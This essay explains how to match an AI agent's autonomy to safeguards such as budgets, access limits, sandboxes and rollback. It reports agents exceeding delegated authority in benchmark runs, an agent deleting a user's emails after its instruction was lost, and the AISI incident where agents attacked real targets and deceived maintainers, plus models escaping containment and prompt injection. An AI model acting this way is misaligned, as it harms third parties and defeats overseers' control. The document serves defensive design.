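# Matching an AI agent's autonomy to its safeguards

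## Capability, autonomy and authority

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools in a loop, using the result of each action to choose the next. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an agent can search files, run programs, send messages or move money. Software engineers were the first to adopt agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, found that programming accounted for nearly half of the agent actions sampled from customer traffic. Customer service, sales, finance and online retail each accounted for a few percent at most.

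Some AI agents now work for long stretches without human intervention. Whoever deploys one has to decide how much it may do on its own, and on what basis. One basis is the agent's ability, so that more capable models are allowed to do more. Another is the safeguards around the agent, such as enforced spending limits and backups that can be restored. People often use "capable", "autonomous" and "authorized" almost interchangeably, which makes the two bases hard to compare.

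### The model and its harness

A language model alone only produces text. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, describe the loop that turns it into an agent. Software sends the model a prompt, the model produces a request for an action, the software carries out the action and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats. The request, known as a tool call, is also text. A refund request, for example, might contain the name of a refund tool, an order number and an amount, and no money moves until another program acts on it.

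That other program is the harness, the software around the model that runs the loop, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. It also supplies the model's memory. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), Claude receives nothing from earlier turns unless the harness includes them in each new request. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus a harness. They read the source code of eleven widely varying harnesses, nearly all built for programming. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research tool, implements a loop, one tool that runs commands, and limits on cost and steps in about 100 lines of code. Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools and a permission system.

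Most controls that people can put on an agent are in the harness or outside it. The harness also changes what the model can do. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 phone-app programming tasks on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The comparison did not hold computing effort equal, so the harness may not explain the whole gap. Even so, each score applies to the model in a particular harness, and an agent's capability can't be assessed from the model alone.

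### Three properties that come apart

Capability is what an agent can do. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person's involvement. Authority is what its owner permits it to do, on which resources and within which limits. Each can change while the others stay the same. People expect the three to grow together in agents, perhaps because they tend to do so in a promising employee.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. An agent with excellent test scores has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. A much weaker agent could have a great deal of autonomy if, for example, it sorted copies of old photographs overnight, unsupervised, in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment that restricts what an agent can reach). It would make many mistakes,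 but the worst outcome would be a badly sorted folder.

Usage figures also suggest that people's habits determine a good part of an agent's autonomy. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across the release of new models, whereas capability alone would have produced jumps. The evidence is indirect, since the users and their tasks were changing too.

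Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has separate settings for authority and autonomy. *Agent approvals & security*, part of the product's manual, explains that the sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, such as which folders it can write to, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. If a user combines "read-only" with "never ask", the agent will run from start to finish without a person but will be unable to change any files. Conversely, an agent that held the passwords to a company's live systems but had to wait for a person to approve each command would have wide authority and hardly any autonomy.

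Gertler and colleagues point out that the two controls also fail separately. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still delete files there without permission. Once a process has escaped its sandbox, no approval rule can contain it.

Being capable of an action does not give an agent the authority to take it. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, gives the example of a machine that can operate autonomously in a warehouse. This does not give it permission to operate at the same level in a care home, where the people around it and the arrangements for supervising it are different. For software agents, Zhiping Zhang and colleagues, in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), treat authority as something a user delegates to an agent within a defined scope. In one of their cases, an agent had permission to consult a programmers' forum about an error, but it posted a reply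 containing sensitive code under the user's name without permission.

Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks around temptations of this kind and ran four leading models on them, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports the results. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. Across those combinations, task success had no correlation with overstepping. Because the tasks were designed to tempt agents, the 19.2% figure is not an estimate for ordinary work. The lack of correlation may not hold more widely either, because four leading models cover only a narrow band of capability. Within that band, though, a buyer could not have used task success to judge whether an agent kept to its instructions.

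### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues measure autonomy by what is left for the user to do. They vary only the user's role, keeping the same model, tools, computer and request, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

When the user is an *operator*, they plan the work and the agent helps on demand. It suggests search terms, summarizes a report when the user clicks a button, and completes lines of code. When the user is a *collaborator*, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the two divide the tasks. The user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any time.

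As a *consultant*, the user can no longer take over. The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which literature to explore further or whether its references look reliable. The user can pause it and ask for changes. As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. For example, it asks the user for a database password or to approve the report format it has already chosen. At the last level, the user is an *observer*, who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues doubt that agents at this level are worth the risk in most cases, but they make an exception for closed environments, where the agent's actions have no effect outside.

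Anyone can apply the scheme by watching a person at work, but it has two limits. First, Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so an agent could count as closely supervised with no human involved. For the purpose of human control, an agent that consults only other software is highly autonomous, however often it does so. Second, the user's role doesn't specify how much authority the agent has. An approver may be supervising an agent that can spend ten dollars or one that can spend ten million. Feng and colleagues propose certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may run. They also note that neighboring levels can carry similar risks, because requiring a user's approval adds little safety if one click lets the agent do something dangerous.

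### ExxonMobil's two scales

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil took the separation further in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They score permission on five Allowed Autonomy Levels, A1 to A5, and ability on five Autonomous Capability Levels, C1 to C5. They credit Feng and colleagues with a clear account of human roles, but object that it contains no procedure for assessing what an agent can do or what might go wrong.

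| Level | Allowed autonomy (A) | Capability (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Performs a single bounded task when a person calls it ("hands on") | Recognizes patterns and returns a result |
| 2 | Gives advice; people carry out every action ("instructions on") | Reasons well enough to help people decide |
| 3 | Carries out multi-step work under supervision ("eyes on") | Plans and uses tools to finish tasks that people define |
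| 4 | Pursues a goal within fixed constraints; nobody supervises the steps ("mind on") | Works out the tasks from a goal and runs open-ended workflows |
| 5 | Acts within policies set beforehand, without routine intervention ("mind off") | Monitors and adapts, and can run a whole operation |

Reviewers first assign the system a capability (C) level, which limits its autonomy (A) level. A C4 system, for example, can receive A4 at most. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable by considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, who is accountable, and what would limit the harm from a failure. If the risk is not acceptable, they choose a lower autonomy level. A1 is the lowest, and a system too risky even for A1 goes back for redesign.

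Reversibility is especially important at A3, the lowest level at which an agent acts rather than advises. Each action at this level needs a person's approval, a way back to the previous step, or some other means of limiting the damage. Zheng and colleagues contrast two agents. One commits changes to a source-control repository, which keeps every earlier version of the program code, so a person can restore the previous one. The other, which might run on the same model, generates and executes control commands for an industrial chemical process, where a reaction can't be restored to an earlier state.

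Two systems in use at the company run below their autonomy ceilings. One finds and repairs gaps in the sensor data from drilling. It rates C4 but runs at A3, because an unsupervised repair job can corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who face some 20,000 field reports a year. It rates C3 but runs at A2, where it only gives advice, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record and wrongly sized equipment cannot be corrected once it is down the well. Zheng and colleagues add that a system like the first could start at A2 and move up to A3, without a new assessment of its capability, as the company improves its means of rollback (returning a system to an earlier state after an unwanted action).

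The framework leaves open the hardest step, which is deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It relies on the company's existing questionnaires, which the paper does not set out, and expects other firms to use their own. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a tight scope, yet the ceiling in their table limits a C2 system to A2, which seems to rule out the photo sorter in its sandbox. An A level also combines autonomy with authority, since it rises both when people are less involved and when the agent's scope widens. A company may well want to change only one of these.

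### An online shop

Suppose an online shop has an agent with tools to read orders, issue refunds, edit the shop's database and email customers. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The model produces a call to the refund tool with the order number and the price, and the harness passes the call to the payment system, which confirms the refund. The model then produces a call that corrects the stock count and another that sends an apology.

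Capability is whether the agent understands the complaint and calculates the refund correctly. Autonomy is whether it can issue the refund without a clerk checking it first. Authority covers how large a refund the agent may issue, for which orders, and whether it may change the price list as well as the stock count. These actions differ in whether a mistake can be undone. The shop can correct a wrong stock count if it still has a record of the right one, but it may not be able to recover a mistaken refund. An email to a customer, which Anthropic also uses as an example, is irreversible because no available procedure can undo its effects. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, according to Claude's classification. The share would be much larger for a shop that emails its customers all day.

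A safeguard is a control outside the model that limits, checks, undoes, records or stops what the agent does. It has to be outside the model because an instruction given to the agent can fail along with the agent. According to SmarterArticles, in February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval. The rule was apparently lost when the software condensed her large inbox to fit the model's working memory, and the agent began deleting emails. Messages from her phone did not stop it, so she had to run to the computer.

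The shop could install several kinds of safeguard. A budget is an enforced limit on money, computing, time or number of actions. Access limits, including sandboxes, keep the agent out of data and systems its task does not require. Rollback would let the shop restore its database after a bad edit. A log is a lasting record of what the agent did and under what permission. A monitor is a person or program that examines the agent's activity for signs of trouble. Human approval holds an action until someone agrees to it. An automatic action check is a program that allows or blocks each proposed action before it runs.

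Two such shops, one selling books and the other shoes, run the same model with the same four tools and the same written instructions. At the bookshop, the payment system blocks any refund above a set amount and stops all refunds once the day's total reaches a ceiling. The staff have restored the database from a backup and checked the result. Every action goes into a log that the agent cannot alter. At the shoe shop, the only limit on refunds is an instruction to keep them reasonable. Nobody has tried to restore the shop's backup, and there is no log.

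If authority depends only on capability, the two agents should get the same authority, because they are equally capable. Someone who bases authority on safeguards instead would give them different authority, and would then have to explain how much each safeguard justifies and for which actions. For example, the bookshop's backup can restore a lost order but cannot recall an email.

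## Budgets and access limits

With a budget, a program outside the model blocks any action that would exceed the limit. Companies that want to limit an agent's spending often rely on weaker measures. An instruction in the prompt, like the shoe shop's, works only as long as the model follows it. A warning works only if somebody reads it and steps in, and a bill arrives after the money has been spent.

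*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 incidents of overspending from the public issue trackers of 21 agent-software projects. One Claude Code user lost $235 in four days to a loop that kept condensing the software's working memory. The largest loss was about $2,150. Developers often fixed the fault within a day or two, but Khan found no case in which anyone stopped the overrun before it cost a user money. Khan chose the projects partly because they had such complaints, so the collection is evidence that the problem recurs but doesn't measure how common it is.

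Some agent software has limits that don't reliably cap spending. Khan tested five such programs on a task that makes an agent retry repeatedly, with a cap of two cents. Three counted steps or turns, and the other two tracked dollars but checked the total only after each model call. All five overspent in all 30 runs. A step can cost much more with one model than with another, and in a related test the step counters let spending reach almost 14 times the cap. A check after each call comes too late to stop the call that exceeds the cap. Khan's own program, which set the money aside before each call, never overspent.

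### Reserve, act, settle

The enforcing program first estimates the most an action could cost. If the estimate is more than the available balance, the program refuses the action. Otherwise, it moves the estimated amount from "available" to "reserved" before allowing the action, so that nothing else can spend it. When the real charge comes back, the program records it as spent and returns the difference to "available". Suppose an agent has $1.00 left and wants to make a call that could cost 30 cents. The available balance falls to 70 cents during the call. If the call turns out to cost 12 cents, the balance rises to 88 cents.

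The amount of a refund is known in advance, but the cost of a call to a language model is harder to estimate because it depends on the length of the reply. With Khan's default estimate, the program reserved four to six times the real cost. In a live trial with 40 tasks and a five-cent cap, it accepted 22 tasks and refused 18. Almost a cent was left over, enough for about five more tasks at their real cost but too little to cover another reservation. Counting the input exactly before each call nearly removes this waste but adds a delay of one to two seconds. The estimate can also be too low, because some models reason at length before they answer, and providers charge for this hidden reasoning even though the usual limit on output does not cover it. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own controls.

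A lost reply causes a different problem. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes two workers that may make one payment each. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends a payment request but gets no reply, so the software treats the payment as failed and returns the money to the pool. B uses that money to make a second payment. Then A's original payment goes through, and the two workers have made three payments on a budget for two.

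Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep the money reserved until reliable evidence shows whether the payment happened. If none arrives, the program writes the money off. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, similarly charges the maximum when the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026), a repeated request returns the existing authorization rather than a fresh budget, so an agent can't gain money by asking twice. These rules all err toward spending too little, and some money may stay locked up permanently.

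### The last $150

Suppose the bookshop limits refunds to $2,000 a day and has already paid out $1,850 when forty customers complain at once about a shipment of water-damaged encyclopedias. The shop runs forty copies of its agent in parallel, one for each complaint, and each customer is owed $150.

If the payment system checks the balance before paying and records the payment only afterward, all forty workers can check before any payment is recorded. Each sees $150 remaining and pays $150, so together they spend $6,000, which is $5,850 too much. A more capable model would not help, because each worker read a correct balance and stayed within it.

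Reserving first prevents this:

| Event | Available | Reserved | Paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the complaints arrive | $150 | $0 | $1,850 |
| One worker reserves its refund | $0 | $150 | $1,850 |
| The other 39 ask and get a refusal | $0 | $150 | $1,850 |
| The refund goes through | $0 | $0 | $2,000 |

Every row adds up to $2,000. If the refund definitely fails, the $150 becomes available again and another worker can use it. The 39 remaining customers must wait for a staff member or the next day's budget.

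The check and the reservation have to be a single indivisible step, or two workers could still pass the check together. Khan tested this race on a small scale with three workers that shared a budget of 60 units and each made a call that used 23. When the workers checked first and recorded later, all three made their calls and used 69 units in total, in all 30 trials. When a lock allowed only one worker at a time to check and reserve, none of the 30 trials exceeded the budget. Only one worker passed the check in each trial, because each reservation took 31 units and two would have needed 62.

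An agent may hand part of its work to subagents, which are agents that it starts itself. If each subagent received a copy of the parent's budget, delegating would increase the total that the agents could spend. *Concordat* (2026), a programming framework for agents, therefore takes the subagent's allowance out of the parent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent that gave a subagent minus $50 would have increased its own budget by $50. That version also did not enforce a dollar budget once it had run out. The next release fixed both faults, but a company that relied on the feature in the early version would have had no working limit.

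Splitting a budget also wastes some of it. When Khan divided the 60 units equally among the three workers, each got 20, less than the 31 needed for a reservation, so none could act. One worker had been able to make a reservation when they shared the budget. But if workers lose contact with each other, somebody has to have divided the budget beforehand. Zhu and Wang prove that such workers cannot all remain free to spend the same unallocated money without a risk of spending it twice.

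### Rate limits and circuit breakers

Even a correct daily budget lets an agent spend the whole amount in the first minute. A rate limit caps the number of actions in a given period, which gives people time to notice a problem. But it is a poor substitute for a budget, because a limit of ten refunds a minute still permits 14,400 a day.

A circuit breaker automatically stops an agent in response to abnormal activity, even when the agent is within its budget and rate limit. Financial regulators already require comparable controls on automated trading. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a circuit breaker for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. In one example, an agent keeps restarting a program that fails because of a fault in a database elsewhere. Each restart is permitted, but together they make the outage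 worse. The breaker stops the agent and hands control to a person after repeated failed repairs of the same thing, repeated refusals by other controls, or a change that does not improve the problem that prompted it.

These loops can occur without an attacker. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) defines them as feedback paths that keep triggering costly actions with no effective limit. Simple tests catch some of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests setting a maximum number of steps, for example 50, and stopping the agent when it makes the same call several times or when nothing has changed for several steps. The test for identical calls would miss an agent that slightly rewords each request, which is a reason to measure progress as well.

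A breaker can restrict activity in stages. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper on markets where many agents trade, proposes breakers that begin by slowing particular agents down or charging them more, and go as far as pausing all non-essential activity. At the bookshop, a breaker might first respond to a sudden rush of refunds by sending each one to a clerk. The drawback is that forty honest complaints about the encyclopedias look just as abnormal as a fault. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements, so we don't know how often such a breaker would stop useful work.

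### What a money cap misses

The cost of an action is a poor guide to the damage it can do. For almost nothing, an agent can change every price in the bookshop to one cent with a single database command, or send an email with the customer list attached. Podala Narasimha gives an example from Kubernetes, where the tool that adjusts how many copies of a program are running will shut the program down if the agent sets the number to zero. A control on this tool has to check the number as well as the tool's name.

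Budgets can limit things other than money. Zhu and Wang allow separate limits on things such as the number of changes an agent makes or the disclosures it makes to a particular recipient. An agent cannot trade unspent money for an extra disclosure unless someone separately authorizes the exchange. These limits work well where harm builds up gradually, as with emails to customers, but they don't help where the first action does all the damage. For example, a limit of one deletion a day is too high if the first deletion removes every order.

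*Agent libOS* points out that a budget limits how much otherwise permitted work an agent may run, but does not authorize the work. The shop also needs access limits to control which kinds of work the agent may do.

### Least privilege, credentials and sandboxes

Least privilege is the principle that an agent should have only the permissions its task requires. The bookshop's agent needs to correct stock counts, so its database account can edit those and nothing else. The agent therefore cannot change the price list, however the model behaves. The refund tool could likewise accept only existing orders and pay only to the card the customer used.

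The principle is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs, because an agent chooses how to do its task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has to write a report from a set of records. It could process the records on the company's own computers or send them to an outside service, which would give them to another company. Permission to write the report should therefore not count as permission for every way of writing it, and a program has to check each protected operation as it comes up.

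Credentials, such as passwords and digital tokens, prove to a system that a caller may use it. Podala Narasimha recommends leaving them with the tools, since an agent cannot leak a password it has never had. If the agent does need a token, the token should expire quickly, so that a stolen one soon stops working. An agent acting for a person should also be able to do only what both the agent and the person are permitted to do. Otherwise a trainee at the bookshop who may not issue refunds could have the agent issue one.

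Sandboxes differ in strength. Many companies run programs in containers, which separate the programs but share the kernel, the core of the computer's operating system. A single flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. For code that an agent writes, Podala Narasimha recommends stronger sandboxes that put a separate kernel between the code and the computer's own kernel. These sandboxes hold no credentials, normally have no internet connection and last for a single session. The agent itself still has to connect to the company that runs its model, so that company receives any confidential data in the agent's prompt.

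These measures are meant to hold even if an attacker controls the agent completely. The attacker may not have to break into anything, because an agent may follow instructions that someone has hidden in text it reads, such as a customer's email. This is called prompt injection. The paper argues, following earlier work on agent security, that serious harm usually requires the agent to combine exposure to untrusted text, access to something sensitive, and a way to communicate outside or change things. Removing any one of these greatly limits the damage.

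### Permissions by tool and environment

Podala Narasimha's design turns these principles into a table of permissions, with tools classified by what they do to a system and environments by what a mistake would affect. Developers try out changes in a development environment, test them in staging before release, and serve real users from production.

| Type of tool | Development | Staging | Production |
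|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read data) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (draft a change or do a trial run) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the change and applies it |
| Act (make a change) | Automatic | Notify a person | A person must approve |
| Destructive (delete) | A person must approve | A person must approve | Denied |

The table has no column for the model, so a very capable agent and a mediocre one get the same permissions, while a single agent gets different permissions in different environments. It also has no column for whether the surrounding controls work, although several entries are reasonable only if they do. For example, automatic changes in development are low-risk only if development is separate from production. The design uses more than one control to block deletions in production. Kubernetes itself rejects the command, even from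 an agent that has used a stolen token to get around the other checks.

Podala Narasimha acknowledges that rules can forbid known bad commands but cannot ensure that a permitted one is wise. Approving an allowed restart, for example, may still be a mistake. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller scheme for agents that run networks and computer systems. It ties each level of autonomy to permitted tools, required evidence, independent checks, budgets and rules for undoing changes. The paper's review of the research found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that make changes. The evidence is therefore weakest for the lower half of the table, where mistakes do the most harm.

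### The AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents wide internet access with few limits on its use. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, targeting real people and organizations. They tried to get harmful code into public software and to deceive the people who maintained it. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The most serious attempts failed, partly because a person refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

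AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, so the agents reached the internet without breaking out of their sandbox. OpenAI explained that this access let them find their own tools and work in conditions closer to those of a real attacker. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do, and had not specifically told the agents to avoid such uses of the internet. Some prompts wrongly made the task look impossible without going beyond its scope, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they could have completed the task as intended. The sandbox protected AISI's other systems but not people elsewhere on the internet.

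A money cap would probably have done little, since opening accounts and sending messages online is usually free. A limit on steps might have cut the activity short. The most important control was on internet access, and it would have had to be precise, because much of the activity took place on GitHub, where programmers both download tools and publish code. Blocking the whole site would have kept the agents from tools they might need, while allowing it would have let them post there. AISI committed to finer network controls and to requiring testers to justify internet access each time. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reported that AISI had tightened these controls, added live monitoring and resumed most testing.

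Other incidents that summer had different causes. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that OpenAI's agents had escaped containment before the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, while Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected tests to the internet. An accidental connection calls for better checks on the setup, a deliberate one for narrower access, and an escape for a stronger sandbox. Martin thinks the common failure was a lack of monitoring. Stronger sandboxes also have weaknesses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company set its best models to attack its new containment, they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

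AISI also acknowledged that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. This complicates the case for basing authority on safeguards alone, because the same access became more dangerous as agents became able to do more with it. Whether a limit is adequate therefore depends partly on the agent's capability. The evidence is narrow, since all 19 actions came from two models in an unusual test, and most came from one sustained line of activity. AISI does not yet know how likely such conduct is elsewhere. In a follow-up, AISI (2026) concluded that its own test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

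## Rollback and irreversible actions

Budgets and access limits restrict an agent before it acts. Rollback can reduce the harm from a mistake afterward, though it doesn't make mistakes less likely. Where mistakes do little harm, a company can let an agent act alone. This reasoning applies only to actions that people can undo.

### Three classes of action

People can reverse some actions exactly, such as a wrong change to a stock count when the old number is on record. They can only compensate for others, by taking a second action that leaves things acceptable but not as they were. For example, the shop can ask for a mistaken refund back or send a correction after a wrong email. The rest are irreversible. Nobody can make a customer forget a message they have read, or retrieve a customer list that a stranger has copied.

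*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that have to change course mid-task, formally defines the classes. An action is reversible if a later action can restore the world exactly as it was. It is compensable if no exact inverse exists but a later action can bring the world to an acceptable state, and irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive. Somebody has to decide what is acceptable and what costs too much, so two companies could classify the same refund differently.

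*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, the party responsible must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If the bookshop's agent sets a price to one cent, the shop can restore the old price exactly only until a customer sees the new one. After that, the shop may have to honor an order or settle a dispute.

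Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read, they classified 31 as allowing exact restoration and put 115 in the most severe class, which includes any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders. These labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI assistant's help and agreed with only 75 of the 148 labels he rated. Where he disagreed, he mostly judged the tools to be more severe. The 115 tools are about a fifth of the total, while only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample were irreversible. Anthropic counted calls rather than tools, and agents probably read and edit files much more often than they publish anything.

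Whether an action can be undone also depends on the system around it. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab on the cloud company Railway's blog, gives an example. Until April 2026, customers who deleted a storage volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion made through the company's programming interface was immediate and permanent. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface, which made these deletions reversible for two days without changing any agent.

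*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends judging an undo by its consequences, because reverting a file does not retract a software release, and canceling a tool call does not remove data that someone has already copied. The paper concludes that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, likewise argues that an agent's limits should depend on how easily its actions can be reversed, along with the possible harm, the uncertainty and the chance that someone will notice a failure.

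### Snapshots and the 10:50 deletion

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment. To recover from a mistake, someone chooses a snapshot taken before it, checks that snapshot and replaces the current state with it.

Suppose the bookshop backs up its database every hour on the hour and receives an order every two minutes. At 10:50 the agent, which is supposed to be removing duplicates, deletes every order. The latest backup is from 10:00, so restoring it loses the 25 orders received since then. With hourly backups the loss can reach 30 orders, and it averages 15 if the deletion is equally likely at any time. Backups every five minutes would reduce the loss to at most three orders.

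The database is only part of what changed that morning:

| Between 10:00 and 10:50 | After the shop restores the 10:00 copy |
|---|---|
| Customers placed 25 orders | The orders are missing, but the customers have paid |
| The agent issued four refunds | The money is gone, and so are the shop's records of the refunds |
| The agent sent 30 emails | All 30 are still in the customers' inboxes |
| A clerk corrected 12 prices | The 12 wrong prices are back |

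Late discovery makes the loss worse. If nobody notices the deletion until 11:20, the 11:00 backup already contains the damage. The staff have to use the 10:00 copy, and they lose 80 minutes of business, or 40 orders, unless they first save the orders that have arrived since the deletion. Some databases keep a continuous history of recent changes, which would let the shop return to 10:49 and lose almost nothing. Replit, a service on which people build software with an AI agent, keeps 7 or 28 days of this history for live databases, depending on the customer's plan, according to its *Data recovery* page. The page also warns that restoring the database does not restore the program code, and restoring the code does not restore the database, so a careless restore can leave the two mismatched.

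Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens to people's later work when an agent's mistake is undone. They tried three ways to undo an agent's edit to a small text file that someone else had since edited. Restoring the old copy always erased the other person's work. Restoring it only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit protected that work but left the mistake in place. Merging the versions removed the mistake and kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but not when they overlapped. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also erased a row someone had since added to it, even though the database then looked the same as it had at the start. These were small tests on invented data, so they show how a restore can go wrong but not how often.

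### Transactions, sagas and staging

A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The database treats the changes as provisional until every step succeeds and the program commits them. If a step fails, the database discards them all. An agent that moves a book from one order to another inside a transaction can't leave it in both.

*Cordon* (2026) extends the idea to agents that use several tools. It holds their effects in a transaction and discards them if the work goes wrong. On 45 risky workflows, agents used 24–28% fewer tokens with *Cordon* than without it, and calls to the model fell from 162 to between 119 and 127. The slower cases were mostly those in which an agent deleted many things and *Cordon* had to abort. In separate tests with scripted failures, rollback took 2.9% of the running time. Rollback can therefore take little time, at least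 for effects that the system controls. A transaction in the bookshop's database does not cover charges made through the payment company or emails in a customer's inbox.

Sagas cover more ground but restore less. The database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced them in 1987 for transactions that run so long that they would keep other users waiting for the same data. A saga splits the long transaction into short ones that commit immediately, and pairs each with a compensating step. If a later step fails, the program runs the compensating steps for the completed ones in reverse order. Suppose the bookshop sells a rare atlas, and the courier then refuses the parcel:

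| Completed step | Compensating step | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reserve the atlas | Release it | Nothing, unless another buyer has given up |
| 2. Charge the card | Refund the charge | Two entries on the customer's statement |
| 3. Email a confirmation | Email an apology | A customer who has read both |

The program sends the apology, then refunds the charge, then releases the atlas. SagaLLM, a 2025 system by Chang and Geng, applies this method to agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM uses a language model's logic to create the compensating steps when it plans the work. A bad plan could therefore include bad compensating steps, which weakens the claim that the safeguard is outside the model.

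*Atomix* (2026) compared methods on 30 retail customer-service tasks, with faults injected at a rate of 30%. Its own method finished 57% of the tasks cleanly, meaning with no leftover effects, duplicates or unfinished compensation. Six alternatives, including a saga, finished between 0% and 7% cleanly. *Atomix* helped most when an action had taken effect but the reply never arrived. Such a lost reply also defeats a carelessly designed budget. It undermines rollback because a program that has wrongly recorded a payment as failed won't refund it.

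Staging holds an action before it takes effect. Railway's dashboard, for instance, lists a customer's changes for review and applies them only when the customer deploys them. The bookshop could hold each email in an outbox for ten minutes. If someone noticed the 10:50 deletion at once, the staff could still stop every email the agent had written since 10:40. Staging can stop an email, which snapshots, transactions and sagas can't recall, but only if somebody notices the problem during the delay. It also delays every legitimate reply by ten minutes. A less disruptive precaution is to put the irreversible step last. If the agent confirms a sale only after the courier has accepted the parcel, it won't need to apologize to the customer when the courier refuses one.

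Measurements like these are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and none of them measured how well recovery worked.

### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Many harnesses let users rewind an agent's own state, which consists of its conversation and notes, to an earlier point. *Revisable by Design* observes that this state is always recoverable, because the software can cut off the later text. The agent's effects on the world may not be reversible, so after a rewind the agent may have no memory of something it has already done.

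*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes an agent that has to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number for the payment, and the bank makes the transfer. The agent then crashes, and the harness restores it to a point just before the payment. The payment now appears to the agent not to have been made, so it sends the request again. Banks guard against duplicate payments by ignoring a second request with the same reference number. An ordinary program would reuse the number, but a language model writes the request again from scratch and makes up a new one. The bank therefore treats the request as a new payment, and Bob receives $1,000.

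In a test with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all ten runs that included a restore and in none of the ten that did not. Zheng, Yang and colleagues also surveyed twelve popular agent frameworks and found none that guaranteed an action would run only once. A restore can also give an agent back a manager's single-use approval with no memory of having used it, and the agent can then use it for something the manager never saw. In their test, this reuse succeeded when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, and failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

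One proposed remedy, not yet built, is to record irreversible actions outside the agent and compare each new request with that record after a restore. The comparison would rely on another language model, which could make mistakes. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent and its working environment together and lets the agent keep a memory of earlier attempts. This prevents some confusion, but it can't restore an outside system such as a bank.

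More simply, the bookshop's payment system can identify each refund by its order number, rather than by a reference the agent invents, and reject duplicates. The record of paid refunds has to stay in the payment system. If it were in the shop's own database, restoring the 10:00 copy would erase it, and the agent could repeat all four of that morning's refunds.

### Reversing actions across organizations

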